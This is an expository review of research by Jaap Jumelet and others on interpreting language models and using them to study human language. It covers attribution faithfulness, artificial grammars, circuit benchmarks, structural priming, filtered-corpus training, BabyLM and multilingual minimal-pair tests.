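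Another assumption is that a perfect model's strongest interactions must follow the grammar. They do in the invented string, but only because of the baseline. Suppose a neutral symbol replaces the removed brackets and the model rejects any string that contains it. Removing any bracket from "({})" then changes the output to 0, and the Shapley Interaction Index gives all pairs the same score, 1/3. These scores correctly describe how the model responds to missing brackets, but they don't show which brackets match. So a method's low score in these experiments does not prove it unfaithful. A high score is better evidence, since a method is unlikely to recover the rules of nested brackets by accident.

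### An artificial language closer to English

Later the same year, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Transparency at the Source*, tried to create an artificial language closer to English than strings of brackets. They derived a probabilistic grammar from 500,000 automatically parsed sentences from books. A simple grammar can record that "dogs" is a noun and "bark" a verb, but not that dogs are more likely to bark than cats. To capture such differences, they repeatedly split grammatical categories into finer ones, keeping a split if it made the text sufficiently more probable. The 96 original categories became 718, and the final grammar had 2.5 million rules. They used it to generate 7.5 million sentences, or 97 million tokens (words and punctuation marks), to train language models on.

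Because they knew the source of the text, they could calculate how well a perfect model would predict it. They measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability of each word. A perplexity of 64 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 64 equally likely words. For a causal model, the grammar's probability for the next word is

P(next word | words so far) = P(words so far and next word) / P(words so far),

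where both probabilities on the right cover every sentence that begins with those words. For a masked model, they derived an efficient way to calculate

P(hidden word | other words) = Σ P(hidden word | category) × P(category | other words),

where the sum runs over the grammar's categories.

The best possible perplexity for masked prediction was 63.9, and DeBERTa, a masked Transformer, reached 71.1, about 11% higher. For causal prediction, the best possible perplexity was 183.1, and a small GPT-2 came closer, reaching 192.8, about 5% higher. But the best possible causal figure comes from a sample of only 1,100 tokens, because the program that calculated it was slow.

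They also trained a probe to predict each word's part of speech from DeBERTa's activations. They tested it on words that were not in its training data, so it could not succeed by memorising each word's usual category. It was right about 90% of the time, and part-of-speech information was present from around the third layer onwards. The probe did worse on words where DeBERTa's probabilities were further from the grammar's, with a correlation of −0.51. They concluded from this that representing part-of-speech information is "a prerequisite for competent language model performance".

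A correlation cannot show that the information is a prerequisite, because unusual contexts may make some words harder both for DeBERTa to predict and for the probe to classify. In fact, the probe's confidence in the correct category correlated at 0.54 with the grammar's own probabilities, which do not depend on DeBERTa. To show that the information is a prerequisite, the researchers would have had to erase it, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, and see whether DeBERTa's predictions moved away from the grammar's.

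The artificial text also lost some of what makes English predictable. When Jumelet and Zuidema trained the same architectures on the 500,000 original sentences, DeBERTa reached a perplexity of 41.1 and GPT-2 reached 115.0. Both had much higher perplexity on the artificial text, even though they trained on 15 times as many sentences. The grammar reproduced the patterns of which words occur together in real text better than a simpler grammar did, but not completely.

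They also did not use the larger language to test feature interactions, which Jumelet describes in his thesis as a natural next step, so the Attribution Generalisation problem remained open. Such a test would need a new argument for what the model relies on, because DeBERTa predicts this language well but not perfectly.

### Turning to the model's own parts

By the end of his thesis, Jumelet had come to think the focus on feature interactions "may have been suboptimal". He explains that mechanistic interpretability was still very new when he began the study in 2021. He still values the higher-level descriptions that attribution provides, but suggests that faithfulness may be less of a problem for methods that work with a model's own components.

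Jumelet had already started moving in this direction in *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023), a paper he co-wrote, which described mechanistic methods as "likely to provide more faithful insight". The paper's own method is for Transformers with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. The decoder normally uses the encoder's last layer, but DecoderLens gives it an earlier one, so the output shows how far the encoder has got by that layer.

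Langedijk and colleagues tested their method on a small model trained to find values that make a logical formula true. For "either not d or not a, but not both", the decoder made both a and d false when given the third layer's output, which satisfies each negation separately but breaks the formula. With the fourth layer's output, it gave a correct answer. They treat such outputs as a source of hypotheses about a model's strategy, to be used alongside other methods.

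In the 2024 conference tutorial *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues argued that probing, attribution and other methods that ignore a model's architecture give conflicting results and are unstable across domains. They recommended methods built around the Transformer, such as finding circuits or measuring how attention mixes information between words.

Later tests of mechanistic methods on models with known circuits only partly support Jumelet's hope. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to use a known circuit to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom met, and Tom handed a book to" with "Anna". They then scored each method on how well it ranked the circuit's connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81, so the circuit was at least partly recoverable. This mechanistic method still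 relies on attribution, because it estimates the importance of connections with integrated gradients, a technique first developed to attribute predictions to inputs.

Activation patching, which replaces the signal on one connection at a time and measures the exact effect, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given this slow method too few examples, and that testing connections one by one may not predict what happens when several change together. The same problem arises when words interact as input features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved results on the same benchmark.

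Choosing a baseline is a problem here too. One fast approximation of patching recovered the known circuit slightly better when it replaced signals with their averages (0.78) than with signals from a contrasting sentence (0.73). Nobody knows GPT-2's true circuit, so there Mueller and colleagues instead measured how far the outputs of the circuits they found were from the full model's. Averages did much worse on this test, with a distance of 0.29 compared with 0.03 for contrasting sentences. The researchers point out that the test itself uses contrasting sentences, so it favours circuits found the same way.

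Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this effect directly in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. Researchers usually judge a circuit by replacing all signals outside it and checking whether the model's output stays the same. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of equally large circuits and measured how often the circuit with the better score matched fewer of the full model's answers on new inputs. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in ordinary language models, this happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

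The choice of replacement could greatly change the result. For circuits that complete a range of years with a later year, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other inputs, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In one model with a known mechanism, an altered circuit ranked above the true one in 71.7% of comparisons when the replacements were zeros. But Geng and colleagues always used signals from other inputs to decide which circuit was really better, so their comparison partly favours that choice.

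## What language models can say about human language

So far, linguistics has served as a way to study models. In the last chapter of his thesis, Jumelet asks how models can help linguists study language, which he says researchers have explored less. He describes four uses.

If a network that only learns to predict words forms the same abstraction that linguists have proposed, Jumelet takes this as a sign that the abstraction may be the "correct" one (the quotation marks are his). Models can also suggest hypotheses to test on people. His example is a study in which Yair Lakretz and colleagues used models' behaviour on complicated agreement patterns to predict how people would process them, and later confirmed the predictions in experiments. Models could also help researchers study language acquisition, because a researcher can control all of a model's input, which nobody can do with a child's.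 Researchers have also used models' activations to reconstruct people's brain scans and found fine-grained similarities between the two.

Jumelet claims that models are useful instruments, and a model can be useful in these ways without working as a person does. He doesn't claim that models work like people. In his thesis, he asks whether models' generalisations indicate how people process language, and leaves the question open.

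Of these uses, confirmation needs the most care. An abstraction may help a model predict the human-written text it learns from even if people's minds don't represent that abstraction. And, as the work on probes showed, finding the abstraction in a model's activations doesn't mean that the model uses it.

### Structural priming

Most of Jumelet's direct comparisons with people concern structural priming, the tendency to repeat, or more easily process, a recently encountered sentence structure. *Probing by Priming* (Jumelet, 2022) describes the classic experiment, which the psychologist Kathryn Bock introduced in 1986. After reading "A rock star sold an undercover agent some cocaine", people become more likely to describe a picture as "A man is reading a boy a book" rather than "A man is reading a book to a boy". Linguists call the first structure a double object and the second a prepositional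 object.

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, adapted this for models by measuring how probable a fixed target sentence is after two different primes:

Priming Effect = log P(target | prime with the same structure) − log P(target | prime with the other structure).

For the target sentence "The professor sent the tea to the band", the matching prime is "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" and the other prime is "A pilot bought an attorney a pie". If the target had a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the matching prime and 1 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the other (invented numbers, but of a realistic size), the Priming Effect would be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The target shares no words with either prime, so repeated words can't explain the difference.

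Sinclair and colleagues generated about 1.3 million such pairs from templates for a collection called Prime-LM, which also covers active and passive sentences. In GPT2-large, the matching prime made the target more probable in 60.5% of cases for actives, 81.0% for passives, 65.4% for prepositional objects and 72.1% for double objects. Of the eleven models they tested, only GPT2-large and the larger GPT2-XL showed a positive average effect for all four structures.

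They then varied one factor at a time in GPT2-large. Words with related meanings, such as "glass" and "bottle", strengthened priming, and repeating the verb strengthened it more than repeating the nouns. They also placed the prime among three filler sentences like "You might come". Priming was strongest when the prime came right before the target, and for double and prepositional objects it dropped drastically when the prime came first.

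The effect also grew steadily as the number of matching primes rose from one to five, which Jumelet presents as another parallel with people. But the formula for this test compared the five matching primes with a single prime of the other structure. Five short template sentences may make a sixth more probable whatever their structure, so some of the growth may not be due to priming. Five primes of the other structure would have been a fairer comparison.

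People show similar priming after absurd and sensible sentences, but after absurd primes like "The iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the model's priming effect turned negative for active and prepositional-object targets and shrank for the others. Sinclair and colleagues concluded that the model's encoding of structure is not fully independent of meaning.

### Surprising primes

People respond more strongly to an unusual prime than to a common one, which psycholinguists call the inverse frequency effect. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair, 2024) looks for this effect in eight models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon. It fits a regression to 30,000 prime-target pairs to see what predicts the strength of priming. The table lists some of the coefficients and compares them with findings about people.

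| What strengthens priming | Prepositional-object target | Double-object target | In people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime and target share a verb | 1.40 | 1.59 | Yes |
| They share determiners ("a", "the") | 0.95 | 1.64 | Reported, but little studied |
| They share a preposition | 1.07 | 0.22 | Not found |
| The matching prime is less probable | 0.40 | 0.49 | Yes |
| The prime's verb usually prefers the other structure | 0.11 | 0.23 | Yes |

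The last two rows show the inverse frequency effect. Together, the factors explained only about a quarter of the variation, so most of what drives priming in these models remains unknown.

Jumelet and colleagues call the parallel striking because of how the effect is usually explained in people. According to one influential theory, people learn from prediction errors, so a surprising sentence changes their expectations more. This leaves patterns in what they write, and models could pick up those patterns without learning in the same way. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, also found the effect, which was stronger in larger models. They argue that models do compute something like an error signal while processing their input, even though their weights don't change.

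The priming results fit both explanations. Jumelet and colleagues suggest training models on text with controlled statistics, to check that the effect isn't a by-product of something else. In his thesis, Jumelet also proposes removing patterns from the training text to find out which ones priming depends on, and looking for the circuits that produce it.

The models also differed from people in showing stronger priming for double objects than for prepositional objects, the reverse of the typical human pattern. The inverse frequency effect, in which less expected structures prime more strongly, might help to explain this. Most verbs in the test were more probable with a prepositional object in the models, while some studies find that American English speakers use double objects about twice as often as prepositional objects. The same effect could therefore produce opposite results in people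 and models. Jumelet and colleagues offer the models' verb preferences only as a speculative explanation.

### Production, comprehension and tests on people

Language models learn only from text that people have produced, which is one objection to comparing them with readers. Jumelet largely accepts this objection. He expects models to follow patterns in human production, and urges caution about comprehension. Some comprehension difficulties affect what people write, but he thinks many others may show up in models only indirectly, if at all.

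This is slightly at odds with his own measure, which scores a fixed sentence much as a comprehension experiment would. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, therefore had seven models complete openings like "The student sent the". The models tended to reuse the prime's structure, more so when the opening repeated a noun from the prime. Double objects increased more in proportion to their unprimed rate, as the inverse frequency effect would predict, but prepositional objects increased more in absolute terms.

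Jumelet's thesis also mentions a follow-up that uses priming in models to study eye-tracking and brain recordings from people. As one result of that work, Pucci and colleagues report that models predict human priming less well when prime and target share function words, such as "to" and "the". This is to be expected from the 2024 regression, in which shared prepositions strengthened priming in the models but not in people.

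It is unclear how far those brain results extend to ordinary reading. In *Structural Priming in Narrative Contexts*, Guliaeva, Konopka and colleagues (2026) recorded brain activity and eye movements while 22 people read 80 short stories. Their preliminary results showed priming for prepositional objects but not for double objects. They found nothing significant when they looked only at the electrode regions from the follow-up study, which had used isolated pairs of sentences.

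### Learning a construction without seeing it

Some linguists argue that children hear too little evidence to learn certain rules from it, and so must be born with some knowledge of what languages are like. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Jumelet thinks models can offer a useful perspective on it, because a researcher can remove such evidence from a model's training data and see what the model still learns.

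*Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (Patil, Jumelet and colleagues, 2024) extended the method of the monotonicity study to a wide range of constructions, and to Transformers as well as LSTMs. For example, models trained on text without subjects like "The keys to the cabinet", which contain a prepositional phrase, still chose the correct verb form for them. The Transformers were better at predicting text in general, but the two architectures did equally well on the grammatical tests.

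The models must have learned these constructions from something else in the text. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what. For the same 15 phenomena, they used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a model's preference for the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair. They set aside the sentences containing the construction itself, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the text), and retrained.

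Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing similar sentences at random, for all 15 phenomena in all five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. The influential sentences tended to share parts of the construction's structure, and related phenomena tended to depend on the same sentences. Grouping phenomena by this overlap recovered three of the five families that linguists had defined, which is a fairly good example of the confirmation Jumelet has in mind.

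These results are limited in two ways. The largest drops were mostly on phenomena the original models had not learned well, such as one kind of question on which they scored 31%. Also, for plurals, passives and agreement between determiners and nouns, the filters remove the construction only when it occurs with the words used in the test. A model that passes the passive test has still read many passives with other verbs. Passing shows that it can extend a construction to new words, but gives little evidence about whether it could learn the construction without seeing it.

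### Big red cars

English speakers say "big red car" and rarely "red big car", although the second isn't exactly ungrammatical. In *Black Big Boxes*, Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) tested language models for this kind of preference on 9,396 phrases with two adjectives, comparing the log probability of the original order with that of the swapped one.

The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, preferred the original order of the two adjectives in 88.1% of cases when given only the phrase, and in 91.7% when also given the preceding context. But counting which order was more common in the model's training text gave the right answer in 86.8% of cases. Explanations from linguistics did worse; for instance, the idea that more subjective adjectives come first was right in 69.3% of cases.

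In the thesis, Jumelet concluded from an earlier version of this work that the training text directly explains much of the behaviour, and that generalisation beyond it is limited. He acknowledged that this conflicts with the filtered-corpus results and did not try to resolve the conflict. A closer look at the training text might show that the apparent generalisations are memorised patterns. Or adjective order might be a special case, because it depends so heavily on pairs of neighbouring words that learning anything more abstract would help a model little. He proposed investigating this with artificial languages like the one he and Zuidema built, where a researcher knows exactly what a model could have memorised.

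The two results may conflict less than he thought. Counts can predict a model's choices well where the training text contains many examples, and the model may still be able to generalise where it contains none. The filtered-corpus experiments test only cases without examples. Jumelet and colleagues revised the adjective study after the thesis, and the new version supports this reading. They found that the model generalised robustly to adjective pairs it had not yet seen at a given point in training, though they still attribute most of its behaviour to frequencies.

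### Human amounts of text

Today's large models read vastly more text than any child hears, which makes them poor evidence about what a child could learn. Jumelet grants this in his thesis and points to research with smaller models. The objection applies less to the filtered-corpus experiments than to most. Dai and colleagues report that the training text was about 2.4 million sentences of Wikipedia, which is within the amount of language a person might meet while growing up. But children don't learn to talk from encyclopedia articles, and the models went through the text 40 times.

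Jumelet has since helped organise BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on human-scale amounts of text. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2026) presents a multilingual counterpart, which aims to provide the equivalent of 100 million English words in each of 45 languages. The text is chosen to resemble what people encounter from birth until they have acquired their native language.

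The BabyLM competition rewards efficient learning, which isn't the same as learning the way a child does. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *Findings of the Fourth BabyLM Challenge & Workshop* that more passes over the training text were associated with better results. The winners of the new multilingual track used parallel texts written by a large language model. Such texts may carry over knowledge from a model trained on far more language than a child hears, so these entries are weaker evidence about how children acquire language than their small training sets suggest.

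The kind of text a model is trained on might also matter. Earlier research had found that English models trained on speech to children could outperform models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. In *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with causal and masked models in English, French and German, on three sets of minimal pairs. In most cases the Wikipedia models did better. The researchers suspected that the tests were unfair because a word may be common in one kind of text and rare in the other, so they built a new test that controls for word frequency. Speech to children still gave no advantage in learning syntax. This weakens the idea that the wording of such speech alone makes grammar easier to learn, though the speech may still help children, who hear it while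 looking at things and talking back.

### Beyond English

Most of the evidence above comes from English, and Jumelet ends his thesis by warning about this. He notes that some languages are harder for current methods to model than others, and that differences in the amount of available text only partly explain why.

His main response has been to build tests. For *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2026) automatically generated more than 128,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages from existing grammatical databases. Chen and Jumelet used this test to compare sentence probabilities with prompting. All the pairs concern subject-verb agreement, so the test covers little grammar despite its many languages.

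*TurBLiMP* (Başar, Padovani and colleagues, 2025), which Jumelet co-wrote, covers 16 phenomena in a single language, Turkish, with 1,000 pairs for each, and includes judgments from people. Even leading models struggled with some phenomena that people found easy. Turkish word order is flexible, and some models responded differently from people when it changed, which tests in English alone would not have shown.

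### The dispute over linguistic theory

Some critics think none of this matters to linguistics. Futrell (2026) summarises their argument in *What can language models tell us about language?* as saying that a language model is an engineering product, no more relevant to human language than an aeroplane is to ornithology. Futrell, a language scientist at the University of California, Irvine, answers with an example from vision. Networks trained on natural images developed units that respond to edges, much like cells in a monkey's visual cortex. This helped explain why brains detect edges, although the networks do not capture everything about vision.

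The psychologist Steven Piantadosi is at the other extreme, with a paper titled *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. Noam Chomsky's approach holds that people are born with constraints specific to language. Futrell rejects the idea that models can replace linguistic theories. He and Kyle Mahowald argue for treating models as systems to compare with people, which is close to Jumelet's position.

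But Futrell claims more than Jumelet does in his thesis. Futrell regards the mechanisms found in models as viable hypotheses about how the brain implements syntax. He also argues that learners may not need built-in restrictions on which grammars they can consider, because a general preference for simple solutions could have the same effect.

Critics have also challenged the evidence. Futrell and his colleagues reported that models trained on a childhood's worth of text learn many of the limits on forming questions. For example, English allows "I know what she dropped" but not "I know what he laughed after she dropped". Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir replied that models fail on related constructions, including sentences where one phrase fills two gaps, as in "the report that she filed without reading". Futrell disputes that these are clear failures, and adds that even clear failures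 would not undermine what the models did learn. That defence works if the constructions involve separate rules, but a linguist who derives them all from a single rule could fairly conclude that the models had learned something else.

Another test is whether models find human languages easier to learn than languages no human could speak. Futrell and colleagues trained models on English with an unnatural rule that moves a verb's ending a fixed number of words to the right. Jumelet concludes from such experiments that models have a bias that partly fits human language but is weaker than people's. He suggests that part of this bias is a preference for keeping related words close together. He acknowledges that other researchers have found impossible languages that models seem to learn more easily than real ones.

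In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained models on altered versions of real languages and found that the more irregular the word order, the harder the text was to predict. Reversing whole sentences made little difference, which fits Futrell's suggestion because reversal leaves related words as close together as before.

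They also wanted to know why Czech allows free word order and English does not. Whether a language's order was free or fixed did not explain how much difficulty the changes caused. The best predictor was the structure of the language's vocabulary, including the fragments into which software splits words before a model reads them. Children don't receive language in those fragments, so part of what makes a word order learnable for a model may not apply to people.
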